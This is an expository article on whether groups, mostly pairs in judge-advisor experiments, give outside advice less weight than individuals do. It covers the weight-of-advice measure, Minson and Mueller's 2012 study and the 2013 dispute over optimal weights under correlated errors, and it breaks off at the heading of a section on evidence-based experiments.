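# How Groups and Committees Take Advice Compared with Individuals

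## How experiments measure the use of advice

Psychologists and management researchers study advice taking, which is how people use someone else's opinion when they have a judgment of their own to make. Most of this work concerns people who decide alone. But groups make many important decisions, such as when a board approves a merger or a panel of doctors agrees on a diagnosis, and they often hear from an outsider first. Since 2012, psychologists have run experiments on whether groups use outside advice as well as individuals do, mostly with pairs of people standing in for committees. Pairs give the same advice about two thirds as much weight as individuals do, and researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how the experiments work and what a good use of advice would look like.

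### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the standard design in 1995. According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), they thought it necessary because research on individual judgment left out advisers, and research on groups mostly dealt with equal partners, whereas advisers and the people they advise have different roles.

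The judge is whoever makes the final judgment. The judge first estimates the answers to a set of numerical questions, such as the population of Hamburg or the year of some discovery. For each question, the experimenter then shows the judge an estimate by someone else, the adviser, and the judge writes a final estimate. Payment often depends on accuracy. For example, an experimenter might give each judge a bonus of 30 euros and take back 1 euro for every ten percentage points by which a final estimate misses the truth. This gives the judge a reason to try to be right, and not only to be consistent or polite.

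When the judge is a group, the members agree on a first estimate, read the advice, and then agree on a final estimate. Experiments differ in how the members reach the first estimate, and the difference matters. In an independent pair, each member writes down a private estimate before the two talk. In a dependent pair, they start by talking, so the first number mentioned can pull the other member's estimate towards it.

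The design leaves out much of how people ordinarily give and take advice. Treffenstädt points out that in many studies the adviser is only a series of numbers that a computer generated or the experimenter took from an earlier study. The judge cannot ask for the reasoning behind the advice, and no adviser finds out whether the judge used it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 empirical articles, contrasts this with organisations, where managers usually know their advisers and have asked for the advice. The design does give the experimenter control. The adviser's number is the only new information the judge receives, so the experimenter can fairly safely attribute a change between the judge's two estimates to it.

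Kämmer and colleagues report that people who had not yet made their own estimate ended up closer to the adviser's number than people who had. The measured weight of advice therefore depends partly on whether the judge took a position before the advice arrived, which committees do only some of the time.

### Weight of advice

Researchers express the judge's use of the advice as a share of the distance the judge could have moved:

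```
weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)
```

Suppose a judge is asked what percentage of households own a pet. The judge's first estimate is 40, the adviser's estimate is 60, and the judge's final estimate is 46. The judge has moved 6 points out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. A judge who stays at 40 scores 0, one who moves to the midpoint scores 0.5, and one who adopts 60 scores 1. The final estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.3 on the advice and 0.7 on the judge's first estimate. The same formula works for a pair, using their joint estimates in place of the individual ones.

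A judge's final estimate sometimes falls outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. In the example, a final estimate of 36 gives a score of −0.2, and one of 66 gives 1.3. Neither score makes sense as a share of a distance, and such scores can become very large when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a final estimate of 50, the score is 10, which counts for as much in an average as thirty-odd ordinary trials. Researchers therefore set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. This usually affects only a few percent of trials, but it gives a judge who distrusted the advice and moved away from it the same score as a judge who ignored it.

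Trials in which the advice equals the first estimate drop out because the formula's denominator is zero. They also couldn't show how much the judge trusts the adviser, since a judge who says 40, hears 40 and stays at 40 might trust the adviser completely or not at all. Such advice may still make the judge more confident, but weight of advice does not measure confidence.

When the judge chooses between options instead of estimating a number, researchers count how often the final choice matches the advice. Treffenstädt notes that this measure is coarse unless the judge answers many questions, which is why researchers often prefer to ask for numerical estimates.

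### Why averaging two estimates helps

A judge who cannot tell whether they or their adviser knows more usually does well to average the two estimates. The reason is arithmetic, and *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives an example in which the true value is 100.

If the true value is 100 and two people estimate 110 and 120, their errors are 10 and 20, so picking one estimate at random gives an average error of 15. The average of the two estimates is 115, which is also off by 15, so averaging gains nothing. If the second person instead says 80, a random pick is still off by 15 on average, but the average of the two estimates is 95. That is off by only 5, because the two errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

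Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it bracketing when the truth lies between the two estimates. Averaging does better than picking an estimate at random when there is bracketing, and equally well otherwise.

A judge who has already estimated 110, however, must decide whether to move from that estimate. Herzog and Hertwig work out when moving halfway to the advice makes the estimate more accurate. If the judge and the adviser err on opposite sides of the truth, moving halfway helps as long as the adviser's error is less than three times the judge's. For example, if the truth is 100, advice of 70 gives an average of 90, which is as far off as 110, and any advice between 70 and 110 improves the estimate. If both err on the same side, moving halfway helps only if the adviser is more accurate than the judge.

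Averaging two estimates helps more when the second draws on different knowledge. Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, then paired each student's estimates with those of another student chosen at random. The two estimates bracketed the true date, meaning it lay between them, in only 17.6 percent of cases, but averaging them still reduced a typical student's error by about 7 percent. The students also estimated each date a second time. Averaging their own two guesses reduced error by 0.3 percent for those who simply guessed again, and by about 4 percent for those told to assume that their first guess was wrong and to think of reasons why.

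The general term for this is error correlation, the extent to which people's mistakes run in the same direction. It applies equally to a judge and an adviser and to the members of a group. If two members share a wrong idea about Hamburg, asking both is not much better than asking one.

If a single judge and an adviser are about equally good, the best weight of advice is 0.5. Discounting means giving advice less weight than would make the final judgment most accurate, so in this case it means any weight below 0.5. The best weight is higher for an expert adviser and lower for a careless one. It may also be lower for a pair than for a single judge, because the pair's own answer already draws on two people. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, add that an earlier comparison, which mostly favoured averaging over choosing the better estimate,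 left out the uneven weighted means that judges often use.

### How much weight single people give advice

Individuals give advice too little weight by this standard. Kämmer and colleagues conclude that in estimation tasks people move on average about a third of the way from their own first estimate to the adviser's. Average weights between 0.3 and 0.4 are typical. Even so, a single piece of advice reduces estimation error by about 20 percent in the work they review. The gain in the Basel study was much smaller, perhaps because the students there so seldom bracketed the date.

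An average of a third can come from three judges who each move a third of the way toward the advice, or from one who ignores it and two who move halfway. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, reports a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. In its model, the judge first declines the advice, adopts it outright or compromises, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. Compromise was the most common response overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but studies and participants varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A lower average for pairs than for individuals could therefore mean that pairs refuse advice more often, or that they move less far when they accept some.

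One explanation for why people discount advice is that they do not understand averaging. Larrick and Soll found that many people believe the average of several estimates is only as accurate as the average judge. This mistake became less common when the experimenters made it easier to see bracketing, where estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. But misunderstanding averaging cannot fully explain discounting. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) found that participants often averaged two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, although the feedback about past accuracy was identical. Discounting therefore also depends on whether one of the estimates is the person's own.

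It is still unclear why judges favour their own estimates over advice. Judges know the reasons behind their own estimate but usually not the adviser's, which may make their own seem better supported, though Kämmer and colleagues also cite evidence against this account. Judges may also believe that they are better than other people. Or they may anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little. Treffenstädt thought that the studies comparing these accounts favoured the first two explanations over anchoring, while Kämmer and colleagues keep anchoring on their list. They also list motives that have little to do with accuracy, such as avoiding the regret of changing an answer on bad advice and the fear of looking incompetent by relying on others.

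Jaquiery defends people's caution about advice in a thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*. He grants that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that their caution makes sense because too much trust can do serious harm outside the laboratory. This seems right as an explanation of why people might bring a cautious habit into the experiment, but it doesn't change the measured loss of accuracy.

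These explanations do not all imply the same thing about groups. If judges discount advice because their own reasons are vivid to them, a pair that has just spent five minutes exchanging reasons might discount it even more. If they discount it because they misunderstand averaging, a pair might discount it less, because a member who understands averaging could explain it to the other.

Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of discounting in tasks where people choose between options, and they ask whether people discount advice in general or mainly when making numerical estimates. Committees often choose between options, so the baseline figure of one third may overstate how much their individual members would discount advice.

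### Three arrangements that everyday talk confuses

People use "the committee took advice" to describe at least three arrangements. In one, a group has to give a single joint answer, as when three doctors must sign one report. No member has the last word, and the adviser is outside the group. The group as a whole is the judge in the experimental sense, and weight of advice describes how far its joint answer moved.

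In another arrangement, a single leader hears from advisers and then decides alone, as when a chief executive consults the finance director and the head of sales. For measurement, this is an individual judge with several advisers rather than a group, so the findings on individuals are the place to start. Kämmer and colleagues report that such judges give more weight to advisers who agree with one another, and Treffenstädt describes judges who ignored the advice furthest from their own opinion. People also seem to share more of the relevant information when they advise one decision maker than when they belong to a group that must reach consensus.

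When a group votes, each member keeps a separate opinion and a rule turns those opinions into a decision, so the group may have no joint first estimate for advice to shift. Every member may give the advice some weight, but the decision changes only if enough votes change. Advice that changes one vote on a board of nine directors can reverse a five-to-four decision but not a unanimous one, even if the director gives it the same weight in both cases.

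Nearly all the experiments on how groups take advice concern groups that must give one joint answer, and most of those groups are pairs.

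## The view that working together makes people reject useful advice

Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller, both then at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, published the first of these experiments in 2012 as *The Cost of Collaboration*. They argue that making a judgment together leads people to give outside views too little weight, whatever the group is like. When Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt published *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* in 2019, they knew of no other published study of how groups take advice.

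### How the claim differs from groupthink

Earlier researchers had blamed closed-mindedness on the characteristics of certain groups. The best-known example is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for what happens when members of a close-knit group want to agree more than they want to appraise the alternatives realistically. The course notes *decision making in groups* illustrate it with the committee that planned the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba for President Kennedy in 1961, and list cohesion among the four group features that Janis blamed for it. On this account, a group whose members are not close should not become closed-minded.

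A disaster like this one cannot show that a committee listened less well than one person would have, because nobody knows whether Kennedy would have called off the invasion if he had planned it alone and heard the same doubts. Experimenters can make that comparison by assigning people to work alone or in pairs and asking them all the same questions. Minson and Mueller's pairs came together to answer a few factual questions, so they presumably had little time to become close-knit. If even they resisted advice, a group does not need to be cohesive to do so.

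In *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the study, Minson said that "the collaborative process itself is the problem." She and Mueller made a slightly milder claim in the paper, that joint judgment *also* contributes to the neglect of outside views, alongside whatever faults a group may have. The groupthink account blames cohesion, which an organisation can reduce by choosing less like-minded members or inviting a dissenter. If Minson and Mueller are right, even a friendly, well-run committee of independent people has the problem, and the organisation would need to change how the committee works.

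### The experiment

Minson and Mueller recruited 252 people, mostly Penn students with some members of the local community, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *working in pairs may not improve performance* (2012). Participants worked alone or in pairs to estimate nine percentages about the geography, population and commerce of the United States. One was the percentage of members of Congress who are Catholic, a question quoted in Roberto's *How Teams Reject Good Advice* (2012).

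All the pairs were dependent pairs. Every judge then saw another participant's or another pair's estimates for the same questions and could revise their own. Judges and advisers could each be individuals or pairs, which made four conditions. The 252 people formed 172 judges, of which 92 were individuals and 80 were pairs.

In an earlier abstract of the work, Minson and Mueller (2011) compared only pairs advised by pairs with individuals advised by individuals, so the two groups of judges might have been reacting to different kinds of adviser. The four conditions cross the type of judge with the type of adviser, which lets the reader compare pairs and individuals who had the same kind of adviser.

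According to the press release, Minson and Mueller offered a $30 bonus for each of the two rounds of estimates, less $1 for every percentage point of error. They are very unlikely to have applied that deduction to each answer separately, because the typical error was about 16 points when Schultze and colleagues reused the questions, and two errors of that size would have cancelled the bonus. Schultze and colleagues deducted 1 euro for every ten points and call their scheme similar to Minson and Mueller's.

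Judges also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that each estimate was within ten percentage points of the truth. Members of a pair gave separate ratings, and the experimenters averaged the two.

The average weights of advice were as follows.

| Judge | Adviser | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Pair | 19.9% |
| Pair | Individual | 19.1% |
| Individual | Pair | 33.2% |
| Individual | Individual | 31.6% |

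Across both kinds of adviser, pairs gave advice a weight of 19.5 percent, and individuals gave it 32.3 percent. If the advice was 20 points from the first estimate, an individual would move about six and a half points towards it on average, and a pair about four.

Unusual openness to advice among the individuals does not explain the gap. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found that individuals moved 32 percent of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37 percent towards neutral ones and 48 percent towards ones who seemed good. Minson and Mueller's individuals were therefore at the low end of the normal range, and their pairs gave a fellow participant much less weight than individuals usually give an adviser who sounds unreliable. However, the standard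 deviation was between 26 and 32 percentage points in every condition, at least twice the gap between pairs and individuals, so the averages do not reliably predict what any one pair would do.

Individuals and pairs both gave advice from a pair about as much weight as advice from one person, even though an estimate that two people have agreed on should be at least slightly better. The weight did depend on how the judge had arrived at their own estimate.

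### Confidence as the explanation

Minson and Mueller attribute the gap to confidence. Pairs were more confident than individuals in their first estimates, and a judge who feels sure has less reason to revise an estimate. In their mediation analysis, the gap in the weight given to advice shrank once they adjusted for how confident each judge was. In the 2011 abstract they wrote that confidence accounted for the whole difference, but in the 2012 abstract they wrote only that confidence mediated it.

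The difference in confidence between pairs and individuals was probably not large. When Schultze and colleagues gave university students German translations of the nine questions, pairs averaged 2.98 on the five-point confidence scale and individuals 2.70. The weight of advice was 0.22 for pairs and 0.34 for individuals. Minson and Mueller also measured confidence rather than manipulating it, so something else about working together could have made pairs both more confident and less willing to revise their answers. Later researchers disagree about how much of the gap in weight of advice is due to confidence.

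Roberto, who teaches management, suggests that a group quickly comes to see itself as insiders and the adviser as an outsider. He recalls a training workshop in which some participants planned a team exercise on stage for a few minutes and then barely listened to suggestions from the audience. The anecdote has no comparison with a person planning alone. Even if Roberto is right, his explanation is an alternative to confidence as the reason groups reject advice. It is still consistent with Minson and Mueller's main claim that working together makes people reject useful advice, because a sense of being insiders that forms within minutes of starting a task would itself be an effect of working together.

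### What the pairs lost

Minson and Mueller argued in two steps that the pairs' low weights made their answers less accurate.

Before receiving advice, pairs made slightly more accurate estimates than individuals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Minson told The Daily Pennsylvanian that she had expected pairs to be a lot more accurate. After everyone had a chance to revise, the pairs' small lead was gone. When a pair received advice from another pair, the final estimates drew on four people but were no more accurate than those that drew on two or three.

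This suggests that the pairs had useful information and did not use it. It could also mean that they had little useful information, if most participants erred in the same direction.

Minson and Mueller addressed that doubt more directly by calculating how accurate the pairs would have been if they had given advice the same weight as individuals did. For example, if a pair first says 40 and the advice is 60, the final estimate is 43.9 at the pairs' average weight and 46.5 at the individuals' weight. If the truth is 55, the greater weight reduces the pair's error from 11.1 points to 8.5. If the truth is 38, it increases the error from 5.9 points to 8.5. The calculation therefore has to cover all the questions and all the pairs. They found that the pairs' revised estimates would have been significantly more accurate overall, and this is the loss of accuracy in their argument.

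Pairs lost accuracy by moving less than individuals did, even though a pair's best weight on advice may be lower than an individual's. Suppose that all the participants are equally good and that the two members' opinions are fully independent, which is a generous assumption for people who started by talking. The pair should then give one outside person's opinion a weight of one third, and another pair's a weight of one half. Individuals gave advice a weight of 32 percent, which is below both figures, so the pairs would still have done better, on average, to move as far as the individuals did.

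The calculation does not establish that pairs use advice worse than individuals do. The individuals in the experiment also lost accuracy by discounting advice. Whether pairs fell further short of the best weight for them to give advice than individuals did depends on how accurate a pair's first estimate is, which researchers began to debate in an exchange of letters in 2013.

"Significantly" here also means only that the gain was unlikely to be due to chance. The gain may have been modest, because errors could rarely cancel out. When Schultze and colleagues paired individuals' first estimates at random, the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth only 9 percent of the time on these nine questions. German students may have shared more misconceptions about these percentages than Americans did.

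### Whether pairs could tell good advice from bad

Another defense of the pairs is that a low average weight does no harm if the judge is selective. Suppose a pair ignores the advice on six of nine questions and moves 60 percent of the way toward it on the other three. Its average weight is 20 percent, the same as that of Minson and Mueller's pairs. If the adviser was much closer to the truth on those three questions and further away on the six, this pair would beat an individual who moved a third of the way every time. Pairs might even be good at this, since one member can notice that the other's reason for an estimate is weak.

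Although talking made pairs more confident, Minson and Mueller found that they were no better than individuals at judging whether their own estimate or the adviser's was more accurate. With 80 pairs, the study could have missed a small advantage. But an advantage large enough to justify how little weight the pairs gave the advice should also have appeared in the accuracy of their final estimates, and it did not.

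Earlier work by Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) suggests why people might be bad at this. They studied pairs whose members had to decide how much to heed each other, and argued that the more two people disagree, the more each attributes the disagreement to the other's bias or error. The person who is furthest off, and would gain most from the other's estimate, is then the least willing to use it. If pairs respond to an outside adviser in the same way, they will most distrust the advice that could help them most.

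### What the experiment left untested

The press release moves quickly from the laboratory to boardrooms and to couples choosing a mortgage. The experiment is some distance from both.

As in many judge-advisor experiments, the advice was only a list of numbers, so the study does not show how pairs treat an expert, or an adviser who can explain an estimate. Minson had some evidence that explanations may not help. In a 2011 reply to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, she described unpublished work in which she asked people to consider a peer's reasons explicitly. They gave the peer's estimate less weight than before, because they thought the reasons were worse than their own. This result seems at odds with her suggestion in the press release that organisations could urge teams to process each other's inputs more thoroughly.

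The stakes were a bonus of a few tens of dollars, and a wrong answer about Congress harmed nobody. The experiment cannot show whether people who are held accountable for a decision later would listen more closely to advice or defend their first position more stubbornly.

The pairs also had to agree on an answer before they saw any advice ("consensus before advice"). Mercier suggested that advice might carry more weight if the pair heard it before their discussion, since it could then support one member's view against the other's. Minson agreed that the result would be different, and expected the pair to do something like anchor on the adviser's number. So even by her account, the 2012 result applies to groups that have already agreed on an answer.

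Minson and Mueller (2013) also did not test the effect of having members write private estimates first, which is a separate choice. They defended their procedure by arguing that people outside the laboratory often start by talking when they make judgments.

Finally, every group in the study had two members. Minson told the Association for Psychological Science that accuracy improves most when a second person joins the first, and that each further person adds less, so a committee of ten probably won't be ten times better than one person. For the same reason, an outside opinion is worth less to a pair than to someone working alone, and Minson and Mueller's critics based their argument on this.

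## The view that groups are right to give advice less weight

In a 2013 letter in *Psychological Science*, Schultze and colleagues accepted Minson and Mueller's data but rejected their conclusion. They argued that a pair's answer already contains two opinions, so a pair should give an adviser less weight than an individual does. Minson and Mueller replied in the same issue that the pairs' answers contained much less than two opinions' worth of information. The dispute depends on how good a group's answer is before the advice arrives.

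### Counting opinions

On this view, if nobody knows who is the better judge, each person's opinion should get equal weight in the average. An individual should therefore give one adviser half the weight, and a pair should give one adviser a third.

Suppose the members of a pair would separately have said 30 and 50, and they agree on 40. The adviser says 70. The average of the three opinions is 50, so the pair should move 10 of the 30 points towards the advice. If it moved halfway, to 55, the adviser would count for as much as both members together.

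The same count works for other combinations. When advice comes from a pair, another pair should give it half the weight and an individual should give it two thirds. A group of N people should give a single adviser a weight of 1/(N + 1), which is a sixth for a committee of five and a tenth for a board of nine.

Researchers still use the rule of one half for people who judge alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on how AI suggestions affect judgment in pathology, treats a 50 percent weight on advice as generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the judge's own estimate. The argument in the 2013 letter implies that this weight would be too high for a panel of pathologists who had already agreed on a reading.

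### The reanalysis

For each of Minson and Mueller's four conditions, Schultze and colleagues took the weight advice should get if every person's estimate counts equally and subtracted the weight people gave it. The shortfalls, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Judge | Adviser | Recommended weight | Observed weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Pair | 50.0 | 19.9 | 30.1 |
| Pair | Individual | 33.3 | 19.1 | 14.2 |
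| Individual | Pair | 66.7 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Individual | Individual | 50.0 | 31.6 | 18.4 |

Both pairs and individuals gave advice too little weight. Pairs fell short by about 22 points on average and individuals by about 26, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .40). By this measure, pairs were no worse than individuals at using advice.

Judges fell much further short when the advice came from a pair than when it came from one person, because they gave the pair's advice hardly any more weight. Schultze and colleagues called this finding "an overlooked gem." They took it to mean that judges recognise that their own answer is more reliable when two people produced it, but don't recognise that the same is true of an adviser's answer.

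The asymmetry makes it harder to credit the pairs with good reasoning. On average, pairs gave advice about two thirds as much weight as individuals did, which is the right ratio if every opinion counts equally. Schultze and colleagues took this as a sign that pairs understand how much less an outside opinion is worth to them. But a pair that was counting opinions would presumably count the adviser's too. The pairs may have come close to the right ratio for another reason, such as feeling more confident after agreeing with each other.

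People sometimes take into account the size of the group that advises them. In the four studies of *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, participants relied more on advice from groups than on advice from individuals, but were only modestly sensitive to the group's size. The increase from one adviser to two may be too small for most people to act on.

Measuring shortfalls in points also seems to favor pairs, because a pair that ignored an individual adviser completely would fall only 33 points short, while an individual who did the same would fall 50 points short. Measured as a share of the recommended weight, pairs did slightly worse than individuals. Pairs gave an individual adviser 57 percent of the recommended weight, compared with 63 percent for individuals. When the adviser was a pair, pairs gave 40 percent and individuals gave 50 percent. Deciding which measure is better requires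 a way to calculate how much harm a shortfall does.

### The best weight when opinions overlap

Equal counting assumes that the members of a group make unrelated errors and that the adviser is as accurate as each member. A more general formula drops both assumptions.

Call the error variance of a single member's estimate 1. Error variance is the average squared error of someone who does not lean towards guessing too high or too low. If the group's answer is the average of its N members' estimates, and r is the error correlation between any two members, the error variance of the group's answer is

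```
V = (1 + (N − 1)r) / N
```

For a pair, V is 1/2 when the members' errors are unrelated (r = 0) and 1 when their errors are identical (r = 1), in which case the second member adds nothing.

Now let the adviser have an error variance of A, with errors unrelated to the group's. If the group gives the advice a weight of w, its final estimate has an error variance of

```
(1 − w)²V + w²A
```

Moving towards the advice reduces the part of the error that comes from the group and increases the part that comes from the adviser. The total is smallest when (1 − w)V = wA, which gives

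```
best weight = V / (V + A)
```

The group should therefore give advice more weight when its own answer is noisier and less when the adviser's answer is. The table shows the best weight for four kinds of adviser. An adviser with A = 4 typically makes errors twice as large as a member's, and one with A = 0.25 makes errors half as large. An adviser with A = 0.5 is as good as two members whose errors are unrelated.

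| Source of the first answer | V | A = 4 | A = 1 | A = 0.5 | A = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, r = 0 | 0.50 | 11% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Pair, r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 16% | 43% | 60% | 75% |
| Pair, r = 1, or an individual | 1.00 | 20% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

With a peer as adviser (A = 1), an independent pair should give the advice a weight of one third and an individual one half, as equal counting recommends. So the pair can justify giving it two thirds of the weight an individual would. With an adviser whose errors are half as large as a member's, the pair should give the advice 67 percent and the individual 80 percent, so the pair can justify five sixths of the individual's weight. The two-thirds ratio therefore holds only for advisers about as good as the members, and groups have less reason to give advice less weight than individuals do as the adviser gets better.

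When advisers are good, everyone can also fall further short of the weight their advice deserves. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, judges gave advisers who seemed good a weight of 48 percent, but if those advisers' errors were half as large as the judges' own, their advice deserved 80 percent.

The formula also shows that subtraction is the right way to compare a judge's weight with the best weight. A judge who uses a weight of w adds an error variance of (V + A)(w − best weight)², so the loss of accuracy depends on the square of the difference in points, not on the share of the best weight that the judge used. If the members' errors were unrelated, the average pair with an individual adviser had about 9 percent more error variance than necessary, and the average individual about 14 percent more. The real losses were larger, because these figures use average weights and judges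 varied widely around them.

The defence of the pairs holds whichever measure is used, but it depends heavily on r, the correlation between the two members' errors. With an individual adviser, pairs and individuals fall equally far short of the best weight if that weight is 37.5 percent for the pair, which corresponds to an r of 0.2. If r was higher, the pairs in the 2012 experiment used advice worse than the individuals did. The average weights are uncertain by several percentage points, so the threshold of 0.2 is rough.

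### How alike people's errors are

Researchers on expert judgment studied correlated errors long before this dispute. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that several overlapping sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for that smaller number, 1/V in the notation above. Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent people.

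Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were correlated as strongly, the thirteen together provided about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. The correlations that Broomell and Budescu collect from other fields are higher, at 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

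These numbers probably overstate the problem because they are correlations between people's opinions, and experts agree partly because they are all tracking the same truth. Two perfect forecasters would always agree and make no errors. Still, experts with the same training and data will often make the same mistakes, and an error correlation of 0.2 is not high.

Correlated errors matter more as groups get larger. If every pair of members has an error correlation of 0.5, the group's error variance never falls below half that of a single member, however many people join. An equally accurate adviser with unrelated errors should therefore always get at least a third of the weight. For a board of nine, the formula gives that adviser 36 percent, compared with 10 percent if everyone's opinion counted equally.

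### Minson and Mueller's reply

Minson and Mueller argued that the pairs in their experiment did not contribute two independent opinions, because the members had started by talking, and people who talk to each other come to share viewpoints.

They supported this with a comparison from their own data. In the condition where individuals advised individuals, they averaged each judge's first estimate with the adviser's, which gives the estimate a pair would have produced by working separately and splitting the difference. These averages missed the truth by 34.4 percentage points, while the first estimates of the real pairs, who had talked to each other, missed by 40.4 (p < .03).

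These errors are puzzlingly large, because the German students who later answered the same nine questions missed by only about 16 points. Minson and Mueller may have measured error as a percentage of the true value, so that an estimate of 36 counts as 50 percent off when the true value is 24. The gap between talking and averaging would matter under either measure.

The result is awkward for a comment Minson wrote in a 2011 online discussion of *The Cost of Collaboration*, which was close to the premise of her critics' argument. She said that pairs are more accurate than individuals partly because their judgments rest on a sample of two estimates, and that this would be true even if the two people only exchanged numbers until they agreed.

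Minson and Mueller then worked out the best weights from the data instead of from a count of opinions. For each question, they calculated how far a judge would have had to move towards the advice to reach the correct answer. If the correct answer is 100, and the judge says 110 and the adviser says 80, the judge needs to move 10 of the 30 points, so the ideal weight is a third. When individuals advised individuals, or pairs advised pairs, the average ideal weight had to be 50 percent, because neither side had an advantage.

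When the two sides differed, pairs should have given individuals' advice 52.9 percent of the weight, and individuals should have given pairs' advice 47.1 percent. Neither figure differed significantly from 50 percent. If each person counted equally, the weights would be 33.3 percent for an individual's advice and 66.7 percent for a pair's.

Putting these figures into the reanalysis reverses its result and restores the original conclusion that pairs fall short by about twice as much as individuals. The pairs' shortfalls become 30.1 points with a pair as adviser and 33.8 with an individual, compared with 13.9 and 18.4 for individuals. A pair's advice is also no longer an overlooked gem, because judges had no reason to give it extra weight if it was no better than one person's.

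The reply is strong evidence against a best weight of one third for these pairs, but weaker evidence that the best weight is one half. The two figures add up to 100, as one would expect if the pairs and individuals were each other's advisers, so they are one finding. Minson and Mueller did not report testing this finding against 33.3 percent. Their result might also have been statistically indistinguishable from a best weight of 43 percent, which the formula gives for an error correlation of 0.5.

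Another weakness of their method is that it takes a simple average of the ideal weights, which counts every question equally. A judge has to choose a weight without knowing the truth. The single weight that minimizes squared error across all the questions is an average that counts each question in proportion to the squared distance between the judge's and the adviser's estimates. Large disagreements should therefore count most, because a poor choice of weight does little harm when the two nearly agree.

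Taken literally, a best weight of 52.9 percent implies that the pairs were slightly less accurate than individuals, with a V of about 1.12. Correlated errors cannot explain this, because the formula gives a V of at most 1, even when the members make identical errors. The formula treats the group's answer as the average of what the members would have said alone. A discussion can produce a worse answer than that average, or a better one if one member talks the other out of a wild guess. In either case V/(V + A) still gives the best weight, but the researcher has to measure V directly.

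### Errors that the adviser shares

Both letters discuss whether the members of a pair are independent of each other, but the adviser's independence from the pair matters just as much.

Suppose that almost everybody underestimates the population of Hamburg. A pair will then be barely more accurate than an individual, but the adviser underestimates it too, and no weight on the advice will remove an error that all three people share. Only the private part of each person's error can cancel, and for that part the three opinions are as independent as ever. If C is the covariance between the group's error and the adviser's, the best weight becomes

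```
(V − C) / (V + A − 2C)
```

If all three people are equally accurate and every two of them have the same error correlation, the best weight for a pair to give a peer's advice is one third, whether that correlation is 0.1 or 0.9. A pair therefore need not give the advice more weight because all three share a misconception.

Talking first, however, can give a pair an error that the adviser does not have, as when one member opens with 20 and the other, who would have said 40, settles for 25. Schultze and colleagues later identified shared bias and this kind of anchoring as sources of dependence within a group, and as reasons why a pair's low weight on advice might be unjustified. By the formula, only errors that the members share with each other more than with the adviser justify giving the advice more than a third of the weight. Minson and Mueller's comparison of talking with averaging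 is evidence of such errors, since all the participants answered the same questions and presumably had much the same misconceptions.

An adviser who errs in the opposite direction is even more useful. In *The benefits of advice utilization from outgroups* (2025), individuals and pairs forecast an American football game after hearing from a fan of their own team or of the opposing team. Using the opposing fan's advice reduced wishful thinking, and decision makers could improve their accuracy by averaging that fan's forecast with their own. Two fans of the same team are likely to share their optimism, so the second does little to correct the first. If the opposing fan is equally optimistic about the other team, giving the two forecasts equal weight cancels the biases, whether one fan or several made the original forecast.

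### What the letters settled

After the exchange, a lower weight of advice could no longer count as proof that groups use advice badly. Both sides now compared the observed weights with a best weight, and both found that pairs and individuals gave advice too little weight. Schultze and colleagues also gave up equal counting as a general standard. They wrote in 2019 that neither weighting all the opinions equally nor taking a simple average of the first estimate and the advice is right for every pair, because groups range from no better than one person to better than the average of their members.

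Minson and Mueller's objection is also limited, because it concerns pairs that start by talking, whereas in most earlier research on group judgment members wrote down their own estimates first. The 2012 data don't show that a pair whose members first made independent estimates should give a peer half the weight. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, a later paper by Minson, Mueller and Larrick, reported that discussion harmed accuracy when people had not made their own estimates beforehand.

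The letters did not settle how accurate a pair's first answer usually is compared with an individual's, how much that depends on whether the members write down their answers before they talk, or whether pairs notice the difference in accuracy. A pair that gives advice a fifth of the weight because its own answer is good makes a much smaller mistake than a pair that would do so regardless of how good its answer was. The 2012 experiment could not distinguish these two kinds of pair because all its pairs worked in the same way.

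## The view that groups use outside evidence better than individuals

Experimental economists have compared groups with individuals differently, and many have come to think better of groups. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that biases and cognitive limits affect individuals more than groups. The experiments most relevant to outside evidence use evidence from marbles or cards, so the experimenter can calculate what a rational person should conclude.

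### When to drop one's own signal

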